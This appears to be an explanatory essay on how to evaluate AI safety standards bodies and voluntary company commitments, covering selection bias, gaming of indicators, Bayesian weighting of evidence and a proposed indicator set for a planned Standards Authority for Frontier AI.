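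*Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact?*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that researchers examined eight projects in depth using process tracing, a method that sets out rival explanations for a result and checks how well the evidence supports each one. In one case, a project had supported a school district's plan and pupils' results improved, but federal money and the district's own reforms were equally important. The researchers nevertheless concluded that collective impact had "undoubtedly" contributed to change in all eight places.

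The eight-out-of-eight result doesn't show that good process predicts success, because the researchers chose those projects for having both strong cooperation and a documented result. Suppose 40 projects have good process and 40 have poor process, and ten in each group succeed. Process doesn't predict success here, but a researcher who visits only eight successful projects with good process will still find that all eight had good process and succeeded. To test the prediction, the researcher would also have to visit the 30 projects that had good process and failed.

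The other projects in the study provide a limited comparison. Five of the 25 had not achieved a change in their target population, and they reported weaker cooperation. But these five were only four to seven years old, while the eight successful projects had taken four to 24 years to achieve results, so some of the five may have needed more time. The sample was also selective, since it came from more than 200 nominations, many of them by the projects themselves, and excluded any project that had run for three years or less.

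Stachowiak and colleagues explained these limits and said they were not trying to prove causation. But the Aspen Institute Forum for Community Solutions, a partner in the organisation that commissioned the study, announced it under the headline *Collective Impact Produces Real Changes in the Lives of Real People*. A funder of AI standards who reads only such an announcement would be more confident than the researchers were.

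### What carries over to AI standards

In both hydropower licensing and European work on AI standards, people with opposing interests negotiate a technical text, and a public authority then decides whether it takes legal effect. It is therefore reasonable to expect that answering objections and having enough experts would improve an AI standard too. The groundwater results also support asking whether weaker groups gained anything from the text, not only whether they attended.

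The size of the effects does not carry over to AI standards. A hydropower licence binds a utility for decades, so the researchers could largely take adoption for granted, but a company can ignore a voluntary AI standard. Public authorities made the decisions in all the environmental cases, but they do not set many of the AI standards. A developer can also train a model to pass an agreed test, whereas fish and wells do not change in response to a rule. Improvement was easier to define in the studies too, because more protection for a river counted as better, while experts still disagree about which AI tests reveal real danger.

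Research on how partnerships measure their own performance does not establish whether early indicators predict later results. Waardenburg, Groenleer and de Jong (2025), in *Performance Management in Collaborative Governance*, reviewed 104 publications on the subject. Only eight were survey-based statistical studies and one was a meta-study. The rest were case studies and theoretical articles.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

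Even an excellent agreement has no effect if organisations ignore it. Challies, Newig and colleagues point out that research on participation has paid little attention to whether the resulting decisions are implemented. AI companies have made enough public promises to allow a partial test of whether such commitments are carried out.

From July 2023, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, report their limitations and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five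 averaged just over 50 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct in either direction. A developer that protects its weights well but doesn't say so scores zero, while one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it can score highly. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, so the true average for model weights is probably above 17 percent. Still, regulators can't rely on protection they don't know about, and a company can usually disclose that an outside auditor has checked its security without helping attackers.

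The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because the promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If all 12 were signatories, 60 percent of the signatories had published a framework, which was the most visible part of the promise.

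In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. All scored low, from 8 to 35 percent. The companies never promised in Seoul to meet all 65 criteria, so a low score does not show that a company broke its word. But the range of scores does show that the indicator "published a framework" covers documents of very different quality.

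Neither the count nor the scores show whether a company followed its framework when it had a model ready to sell. The framework's text may also have changed by then, sometimes without an announcement. *Silent Revision* (2026) investigates such unannounced changes. To measure conduct, an evaluator would need to save the version in force on each release date, then check whether the company had finished the required tests by then and had acted on the results.

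Waardenburg and colleagues describe a more direct check that Dutch prosecutors used in a campaign against human trafficking. The prosecutors and their partners trained hotels to recognise suspicious activity, then tested whether the hotels noticed and reported it. An AI regulator could similarly submit a fake report of a serious model flaw to a developer and see whether staff handled it as the company's policy required. Such tests are cheap, but they work better for commitments to respond to events than for commitments to hold back a dangerous model.

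The studies of companies also do not test whether *better* agreements win more adoption. Researchers would have to compare companies' follow-through on precise, demanding commitments with their follow-through on vague, easy ones. The relationship could well be negative, because companies have more reason to avoid demanding rules. In the linear model, if the link between agreement and adoption were −0.2 and the other two links stayed at 0.5, the correlation between process and impact would be −0.05. A committee that cooperated well and wrote a better standard could then have slightly less impact than one that wrote a worse standard.

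Good process may offset this by making people more willing to adopt the result. Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020), in *Pathways to Implementation*, used the environmental cases to trace how participation leads to stronger decisions and to their implementation. They identified two intermediate steps, in which participants' views converged and participants became more capable of acting. If developers in the cyber group come to agree about the danger and learn to run the tests while drafting the protocol, they may adopt it more readily than developers who are only sent the finished version. This would help only those who took part, and many developers that a standard is meant to reach never attend a meeting.

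### Who joins and who leaves

A standard can look effective because careful companies are the first to adopt it. Suppose four developers adopt the cyber group's protocol and four do not. The adopters averaged one serious incident a year before adoption and the others averaged three, and neither rate changes afterwards. Although the protocol had no effect, a report covering only the period after adoption could truthfully state that adopters had a third as many incidents.

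Comparing changes instead of levels removes this error. Neither group's incident rate changed, so the estimated effect is zero. If the adopters' rate had fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 while the others stayed at 3.0, the estimate would be a reduction of 0.4. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without adoption, which is doubtful if the adopters were already hiring more safety staff. With only eight developers, one bad year could outweigh any real effect.

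The adherence rate can also rise when members leave. If three of four members run the test, adherence is 75 percent. If the fourth then resigns, adherence rises to 100 percent even though no more members run the test. An evaluator should therefore keep every original member in the denominator and show new members separately.

The companies that join a voluntary programme are sometimes the worse performers. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies inside and outside it. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and participants then reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-participants.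 The programme had no explicit penalties at the time, so a poor performer could benefit from the reputation of membership without changing much. The AI commitments made at the White House and in Seoul were also voluntary, which is a reason to check signatories' conduct before treating a signature as a sign of progress.

### From adoption to fewer harms

Evidence that adopting a safety standard reduces harm is easier to find in medicine than in AI, because hospitals perform so many operations that researchers can count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires staff to confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, at set moments. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*.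 The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications from 11 to 7 percent.

The results were much weaker when a whole health system adopted surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain. That is a fall of about 8 percent, compared with the fall of almost half reported in the first study. Complications hardly changed.

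The results may differ because the eight hospitals had volunteered and received close support, and some had more room for improvement. Many Ontario hospitals may also have completed the checklist without holding the conversations it was meant to prompt. Neither study had a control group of hospitals that did not adopt the checklist, so other improvements in care could have contributed to the fall in the first study. A funder who had seen only the early results would have expected far more from general adoption than Ontario got.

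The same could happen with AI. A few developers might run a new test carefully, with help from the people who wrote it, and discover dangerous capabilities in time to act on them. Once regulators require the test everywhere, other developers might leave it until just before a release. An adoption indicator would rise in both cases, so it should also record how developers carry out the test and whether the result can still delay a release.

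AI safety standards are too new for a similar study of harms. Companies have been able to rely on EN 18286 only since October 2026, and the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. For common harms, such as unfair decisions in recruitment, researchers may be able to compare error rates before and after that date. They could also compare systems covered from that date with AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which has until August 2028. Companies may prepare early, which would make the effect harder to measure, but this would still be better than comparing companies that adopt standards voluntarily with those that don't. Such comparisons will not work for rare disasters, so the argument has to rest on whether the tests detect real dangers and whether developers act on them.

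### Fair process as a duty

All of this treats participation as a means to safer AI, a premise some people would reject. Workers, patients or consumers affected by a standard may be owed a say in it and an explanation of who wrote it, whether or not their participation improves the text. Political theorists distinguish input legitimacy, which depends on whether a decision responds to the people concerned, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well it solves the problem. A standard could have one without the other. *Legitimating Corporate Power* applies both criteria to companies.

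Newig (2009) describes how supporters of participation in environmental policy, who once argued mainly from emancipation and legitimacy, moved towards the claim that participation makes policy more effective. The newer argument appeals to officials who want results. But Newig (2007) warned that if participation turned out not to improve implementation, extending it would be harder to justify on those grounds.

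The changing findings from the environmental database show why people with a claim to be heard might not want to depend on such evidence. In 2019, the apparent benefits of participation largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the authority's goals, but in 2023 the main benefits remained. It would be absurd for a community to lose its right to comment on a waste plant in 2019 and regain it four years later because the findings had changed.

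The argument is especially strong for JTC 21, because the EU's highest court regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, and people subject to a law do not normally have to prove that their participation would improve it. On this view, the case for publishing which interests the committee's experts represent does not depend on any correlation with fewer accidents.

However, a fairer process may harm other people. If a longer consultation delays a useful test by a year, the people the test would have protected also have a complaint. A right to be heard also doesn't settle how many seats each group should have, or whether a consumer group may block a text that everyone else accepts. Some duties, such as publishing affiliations and answering objections with reasons, avoid most of this conflict because they take little time compared with the years a committee spends on drafting.

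A funder who accepts the duty should require standards projects to have a fair process, and report on that process separately from the evidence on safety. A committee writing a standard on AI in recruitment would fail this requirement if it excluded workers, even if its text were excellent. Including them meets an obligation, but the committee still needs other evidence before it can claim to have made recruitment systems safer.

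## Combining indicators and guarding against false progress

Weak predictors are more useful when an evaluator combines several, but a careless combination can make a failing group look successful. The simplest approach is to compare the quality of the members' cooperation with the extent of their agreement.

### Strong or weak process, many or few outputs

The evaluator first has to define "strong" process and "many" outputs. For the invented cyber group, process could count as strong if members give reasoned answers to at least 75 percent of objections and the editors have accepted at least one change from every interest category. The group could count as having many outputs if it has settled at least half of its topics. By these rules, it has many outputs because it has agreed on five of its six sections, but its process is weak because the security firm has not contributed any changes.

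| Process | Outputs | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Many | The group works well, or it has chosen easy subjects | Whether any developer would have to change what it does |
| Strong | Few | The group is new, its subject is hard, or its members avoid disagreement | How long each draft has been open, and whether the hardest subject has been on the agenda |
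| Weak | Many | One member writes everything, or a small team of experts works fast | Who wrote the text, and whether the absent members would use it |
| Weak | Few | The group has lost its purpose, or its members are waiting for a law | What each member would do if the group closed |

If members cooperate well but produce few outputs, the funder should be patient, but only until a deadline it sets in advance. Without a deadline, members can always explain the lack of outputs by saying that trust takes time. The funder has a reason to extend the deadline if the hardest subject is on the agenda and drafts are changing from one version to the next.

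Many outputs from a group that cooperates badly are not necessarily a bad sign, since giving up some participation for speed can be sensible. The standards bodies behind JTC 21, for example, deliberately gave their six most delayed drafts to a small team. But the people who stayed away may also ignore the result. For the cyber group, the evaluator could ask the security firm to run the protocol once. If the firm refuses or finds the tasks unrealistic, the five agreed sections are worth less than they seem.

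When a group's process is weak and its outputs are few, more money helps only if a lack of staff caused the problem. If members say they would carry on alone if the group closed, they have little need for the group, and the funder should probably let it close. A group that does well on both process and outputs should face harder questions, because its funder is the most likely to stop checking. By that stage, the evaluator should be collecting evidence that developers have changed what they do.

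Repeating the classification every six months also shows how groups are changing. If a group moves from strong process and few outputs to weak process and many outputs just before its funding comes up for renewal, its leaders may have cut off discussion to get texts published.

### Why a single score misleads

Funders often want one number so that they can rank projects or follow them over time, and an evaluator can produce one by averaging the indicators. In this example, the cyber group competes for money with a group that does moderately well on every indicator.

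| Indicator (0 to 100) | Cyber group | Rival group |
|---|---|---|
| Members that commented on the draft | 88 | 65 |
| Objections that received a reasoned answer | 75 | 65 |
| Sections agreed | 83 | 65 |
| Promised working days delivered | 95 | 65 |
| Rule on when a developer must act | 0 | 65 |
| Average | 68 | 65 |

The cyber group scores higher than its rival, although no result of its test would require anyone to act. Averaging lets its work on the other sections make up for the missing rule, but in practice that work cannot replace the rule. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the rule counts double, the cyber group's score falls to 57 and the rival wins. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much the choice of weights mattered.

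A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalises a very low score more heavily than an ordinary average does. If the cyber group adopted a vague rule worth 10 points, its ordinary average would be 70 but its geometric mean would be 55. The geometric mean is an improvement, but a funder still can't tell from it what is wrong.

It is clearer to set a minimum for each essential indicator and report each one separately. With a minimum of 60 for each, the rival group passes all five indicators, while the cyber group fails one, and the evaluator can tell the funder exactly what is missing.

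Minimums have drawbacks. If the minimum is 60, a group that scores 59 fails, although the one-point difference may be noise, so the evaluator should publish the score beside the verdict. Groups may also stop improving once they reach the minimum. Most groups will fail a long list of minimums, even if they are healthy. If a healthy group has a 90 percent chance of meeting each minimum, and the chances are independent, it has a 73 percent chance of meeting three but only a 35 percent chance of meeting ten. An evaluator should set minimums only for things without which the rest would be pointless, and report the other indicators without a pass mark.

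### How much each piece of evidence should count

Minimums show what is missing, but a funder may also want to know how likely the project is to succeed. A piece of evidence should raise that estimate only if it is likelier to appear in projects that succeed than in projects that fail. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

new estimate = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the estimate before the evidence, s is the chance of seeing the evidence if the project will succeed, and f is the chance of seeing it if the project will fail. The evaluator also has to define success. For the cyber group, success could mean that within three years at least three of the four developers run the test before each release and act on the results.

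Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of such groups succeed. Of those that succeed, 80 percent agree on a work plan in their first year, compared with 40 percent of those that fail. Out of 100 groups, 24 of the 30 successes and 28 of the 70 failures would have a plan. So 24 of the 52 groups with a plan succeed, and learning that a group has one raises its estimated chance of success from 30 to about 46 percent.

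Suppose the group also has a full meeting calendar, which 90 percent of successful groups and 80 percent of failing groups have. The estimate rises by only about 3 points, to 49 percent, because most groups of both kinds have one. The next table shows the evaluator's estimate with each piece of evidence present or absent. The last row adds an event that is rare even among successful groups.

| Evidence | If success | If failure | Estimate before | If present | If absent |
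|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed work plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 30% | 46% | 13% |
| Full meeting calendar, after the plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 46% | 49% | 30% |
| A developer delays a release because of the test, after the plan | 0.3 | 0.03 | 46% | 90% | 38% |

Routine activity is weak evidence that a group is succeeding, but its absence is a serious warning and cancels all the credit the group earned for its plan. A delayed release is strong evidence of success because it hardly ever happens in a failing group. The lack of one proves little, since most successful groups never produce one in the period. Evaluators should therefore use routine activity mainly to detect trouble and rarer events to confirm success.

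The calculation goes wrong if the evaluator counts the same fact several times. Ten indicators as weak as the meeting calendar would raise the estimate from 30 to 58 percent if they were independent. But newsletters, minutes, attendance lists and task groups may all come from one energetic secretary, and would then deserve little more weight than one indicator. The evaluator has to estimate how likely each new piece of evidence is given what is already known. For example, if every group with a work plan also fills its calendar, a full calendar adds nothing once the evaluator knows that the group has a work plan.

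Nobody has measured these chances for AI standards projects, so they rest on judgement. The environmental studies offer some guidance, suggesting that real influence over a decision is a better sign than mere presence. A sceptic who still believes that 70 percent of failing groups write work plans would raise the estimate only to 33 percent. Publishing the assumed chances lets readers see that the disagreement is about work plans and substitute their own figures.

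### What happens when money depends on the score

Once a funder pays for work plans, failing groups will write them too. Suppose that 95 percent of successful groups and 90 percent of failing groups now have a plan. A plan that used to raise the estimate from 30 to 46 percent would then raise it only to 31 percent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

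A committee dominated by developers can easily raise its participation score by inviting a consumer group and listing it on the website, then ignore the group's comments. To check for this, an evaluator can count the group's accepted changes and ask it in confidence whether taking part was worth its time. Reading the comments to count changes is slow, and editors may start accepting trivial corrections to improve the record. Paying small organisations would help them contribute more, though a group that depends on the committee's money may hesitate to criticise it.

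A committee can raise its count of outputs with almost no extra work by splitting documents. It is better to measure coverage, meaning the share of needed topics that the documents address. The list of needed topics will go out of date as AI systems change, so someone outside the committee has to approve additions and deletions. Approval takes time and can delay a sensible change of plan.

Members can also take the easy topics first, which makes early progress look fast. To prevent this, the funder could ask outside experts to rank the topics by difficulty and tie part of the funding to a deadline for one of the hardest. This raises the risk of early deadlock and means the group loses some of the small wins that help members trust each other. Working on one easy and one hard topic at the same time is a reasonable compromise.

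A milestone can be worded so loosely that failing it is nearly impossible. On 3 December 2026, US officials met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates they set. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, which an outsider can check. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, but a company whose committee never meets could still claim it had tried. Even a meeting held on time would be weak evidence of progress, since a committee can meet without finding anything. A firmer milestone would require the committee to publish its conclusions, though lawyers might then make them so cautious that they revealed little.

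Random checks discourage many kinds of gaming. Suppose a group claims to have completed 20 tasks, but four are incomplete. An evaluator who checks five at random has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, with a quarter of the work of checking all 20. The checks are less effective if the group knows in advance which tasks the evaluator will choose.

### Separate reports, shared dashboards and joint reviews

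Indicators improve a project only if somebody acts on them. In the simplest routine, each member reports to its own superiors on its own work. This was not enough in the Dutch campaign against human trafficking. Waardenburg and colleagues describe how the police and prosecutors were used to counting arrests, prosecutions and convictions, while the hotels cared about profits, satisfied customers and their reputation. Combining these figures would not have shown whether the campaign was detecting more exploitation. The partners had to agree on shared goals and measures, although none had clear authority over the others.

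The cyber group has a similar problem. A developer's board may want to know whether testing delays its products, and a minister may want to know how many models the government's institute has tested. Separate reports are still useful for private matters, such as an unfavourable result that a developer will discuss only with its board.

A shared dashboard gives members the same definitions and figures, so one doesn't count a draft as complete while another calls it late. But a red mark beside a missed date doesn't show why the date was missed, and members who look at it separately may each blame somebody else. Publishing the dashboard puts more pressure on the group to act, but also to choose flattering indicators. Research has often focused narrowly on measurement too, and 43 of the 104 publications in Waardenburg and colleagues' review defined performance management mainly as measurement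 and reporting.

At joint review meetings, which Douglas and Ansell study as "summits", partners discuss their results together. The cyber group's secretariat could send out the figures two weeks ahead, and someone from outside the group could chair. Members would discuss only the missed dates and failed minimums, agree on a cause for each, and name one person to deal with it. The next meeting would begin by following up with those people. The share of decisions carried out by then would be a useful process indicator, and hard to improve without doing some work.

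These meetings take senior people's time and can become formalities where everyone presents good news. A group could start with a short dashboard every three months and a joint review every six, then drop the reviews if nobody ever changes a plan because of them.

### Recording progress across the whole field

In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced a shared record of this kind for the whole field. Its Global AI Progress Hub invites organisations to document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, how far they have got and what effect their work has had. The Partnership plans to open the platform to the public in spring 2027 and will publish an annual report assessing the data.

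The hub could make promises much easier to track, because the Partnership intends to follow the actions that come out of international summits. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, argued that the field has plenty of principles but lacks proof. Whether the hub supplies proof depends on how the Partnership checks the entries. Organisations document their own actions, and those with good news have more reason to take part. If 100 organisations report success and 300 never reply, readers need to know about the 300. The annual report is meant to be independent, but the Partnership will be assessing a field that includes its own partners, so an outside review of a random sample of entries would make the report more convincing. Every entry should also give a date and a baseline, because a growing number of entries may only show that the hub is becoming better known.

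In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues study attempts to achieve regulatory interoperability in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. They define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries put the same standard into their regulations. The lessons they draw include agreeing on definitions and measurements early.

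From these lessons they built four "roadmaps". Those for standards bodies, governments and companies each end with measures of success, while the one for civil society covers five elements, including participation and resources. The government roadmap has four overlapping phases:

| Months | Phase for governments |
|---|---|
| 1–18 | Foundations and early standards |
| 12–36 | Adaptable rules and pilot projects |
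| 24–48 | Systems for verification |
| 36–60 | Cooperation across borders |

Giving each sector its own measures is sensible because a government can put a standard into law, while a company can only follow it. The dated phases also help an evaluator decide when a missing result is a concern. In month 20, a government without a verification system is on schedule, but one without early standards is late. But five years is a long time in AI, and a government could finish every phase on time with rules that no longer fit current models.

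The roadmap for standards bodies places broader representation in its fifth and last phase. A body that followed this order literally would invite many of the affected groups only after it had written most of the texts, so an evaluator should measure participation from the beginning. Google's charitable arm paid for the report. The researchers declare no conflict of interest, but readers should consider the funding when they apply the measures to bodies that Google helps to run.

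### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

One such body is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea comes from a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He based it on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that leading AI companies would fund the new body, which would set the benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier".

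On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. The table compares the July proposal, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, with the September plan. Details of the September plan come from Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

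| Feature | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Backing from Washington | No oversight |
| Testing | By the body itself | Support for outside testers; own tests undecided |
| Scope | All frontier models, open or closed, from any country | Meta and many open-model developers probably left out at first |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, then a condition for the US market | Not set out |
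| Start | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The differences show that the plan became weaker before the body existed, though they are not broken promises, because Hassabis spoke for himself in July. FINRA works under government oversight and SAFA would not, so calling SAFA "a FINRA for AI" leaves out an important difference. The other two companies' leaders had also wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a release immediately, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an international forum that would certify countries and companies.

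The federal version stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration, Stan reports. The White House then told the three companies to reach an agreement within the industry before the government stepped in further, according to 李.

SAFA's status is still "planned". The strongest public evidence is OpenAI's confirmation in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, reported in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The name, functions and timetable come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. A news aggregator claimed in October that the body had formally launched, but this conflicts with the September timetable, and no news report had confirmed it by early December. An evaluator should record a launch only when the companies publish a founding document.

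Even a confirmed launch would be weak evidence of success. SAFA cannot succeed without launching, but it could easily launch and fail. If 80 percent of failing bodies of this kind also launch, a launch raises the estimated chance of success only from 30 to 35 percent. A major rival's decision to join would be more informative. If major rivals join 60 percent of successful bodies and 20 percent of failing ones, the estimate rises from 30 to 56 percent. These figures are invented too. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly argued to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by founding another organisation.

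### Who writes the rules

The sharpest objection comes from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and, CNA reports, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails: "The dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but its later conduct fits his position. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed.

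SAFA would decide which models count as frontier, which lends some support to the cartel charge. A low threshold could subject small rivals to expensive tests, but a high one could also harm them by denying them the prestige that Hassabis expects frontier status to bring and by leading customers to avoid models SAFA had not tested. His July proposal would have exempted start-ups and academic systems and given independent experts a majority on the board. Both measures would help, but neither appears in published accounts of the September plan.

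Meta's objection went further. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the earlier government-backed plan and questioned the need for new AI oversight. Both companies have since signed the White House Accord, so they do not reject every common commitment. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, worry that SAFA, which they had no part in designing, will become a barrier to entry.

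Other critics want stronger rules. US senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards. *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* (The Straits Times) reports that more than 20 countries and the EU made a similar demand in September. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) quotes an Indian official with a different objection, that the United States and China should not set safety rules between them. He was speaking about the two governments, but the same criticism could be made of a body run by three American companies.

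Giving other companies more seats could satisfy Gomez, but Sanders would still object because companies would be regulating themselves. An evaluator cannot settle this disagreement by measuring participation, but can report who holds the votes and whether the rules have any consequences.

### A one-page indicator set for SAFA

Design choices made before a regulator opens will decide how well it works, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July. The same is true of its indicators. The indicators below are based on the assumption that SAFA's goal is for outside testers to examine every frontier model before release and for developers to act on the results. The dates and minimums are suggestions, and all months are counted from the launch.

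| Part | Indicator | Minimum or date |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Each developer's current tests, audits, incident reports and safety framework | Before launch |
| Baseline | Promises each developer has already made elsewhere | Before launch |
| Process | Board votes held by the three founding companies | Less than half |
| Process | Objections from outsiders that receive a published, reasoned answer | 80% |
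| Process | Accepted changes from small firms, open-model developers and civil society | Some in every standard |
| Output | Definition of a frontier model, with benchmarks | Month 3 |
| Output | Rules for reporting incidents | Month 6 |
| Output | Test protocol that gives matching results in two laboratories | Month 9 |
| Output | Requirements for auditors | Month 12 |
| Early outcome | Founders' new frontier models that outsiders tested before release, and days allowed | All, from month 12 |
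| Early outcome | Other developers that use the protocol | Two by month 18 |
| Early outcome | Releases delayed or changed because of a result | List each; no target |
| Redesign | The founders still control the board | Month 12 |
| Redesign | SAFA weakens a requirement after a founder fails it | At any time |
| Stop | A founder skips the test and SAFA does nothing | From month 12 |
| Stop | No usable protocol, or a public regulator has taken over the work | Month 18 |

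The baseline matters because the three companies have made overlapping promises. All three signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page agreement that includes internal controls, a team to check them, audits and outside evaluations. If Google hires an external auditor by the Accord's deadline of 31 December 2026, SAFA should get no credit. SAFA could claim some credit if Google later replaced that auditor for not meeting SAFA's requirements. The Paris call may likewise explain why OpenAI and Anthropic adopt a common test, but it is a weaker explanation for Google, which had not signed it.

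*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and differ. The evaluator could use this comparison as a baseline and repeat it later with the same method to see whether the frameworks had moved closer together.

Recording the number of days allowed for testing prevents companies from complying in name only. Hassabis proposed that companies share models "up to 30 days" before release. One day would satisfy that wording but would rarely be enough for a serious test. The number of delayed releases has no target because a company could stage a delay to meet one, and in a year without dangerous models there may be nothing to delay.

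Only three indicators should be strict minimums: the founders' share of the votes, whether the protocol gives the same results in two laboratories, and whether there is a response when a founder skips the test. Failure on any of these would undermine the other indicators. Rivals would have good reason to reject rules that the founders control. A protocol that gives different results in different laboratories cannot support a decision about a release. Everyone else will ignore the test if the founders can.

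The sign about weakened requirements resembles a rule in *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* by ARI, an advocacy group that wants a public regulator to set the standards and never lower them. If SAFA applied such a rule rigidly to individual tests, it could have to keep tasks that every harmless model now fails or passes. SAFA should be free to replace a test if independent experts confirm that the new one protects people at least as well. The timing would still deserve attention if the replacement came a month after a founder failed the old one.

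SAFA may also duplicate the work of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The planners had not decided how to divide the tasks, according to 李, and some doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests. SAFA would fill a gap if it ran tests that CAISI cannot, but if it repeated CAISI's tests with friendlier testers, developers could choose the result they prefer. An evaluator could compare the two bodies' results on the same models. If the results differ and developers publish only SAFA's, that would justify a redesign even if SAFA had met every date in the table.
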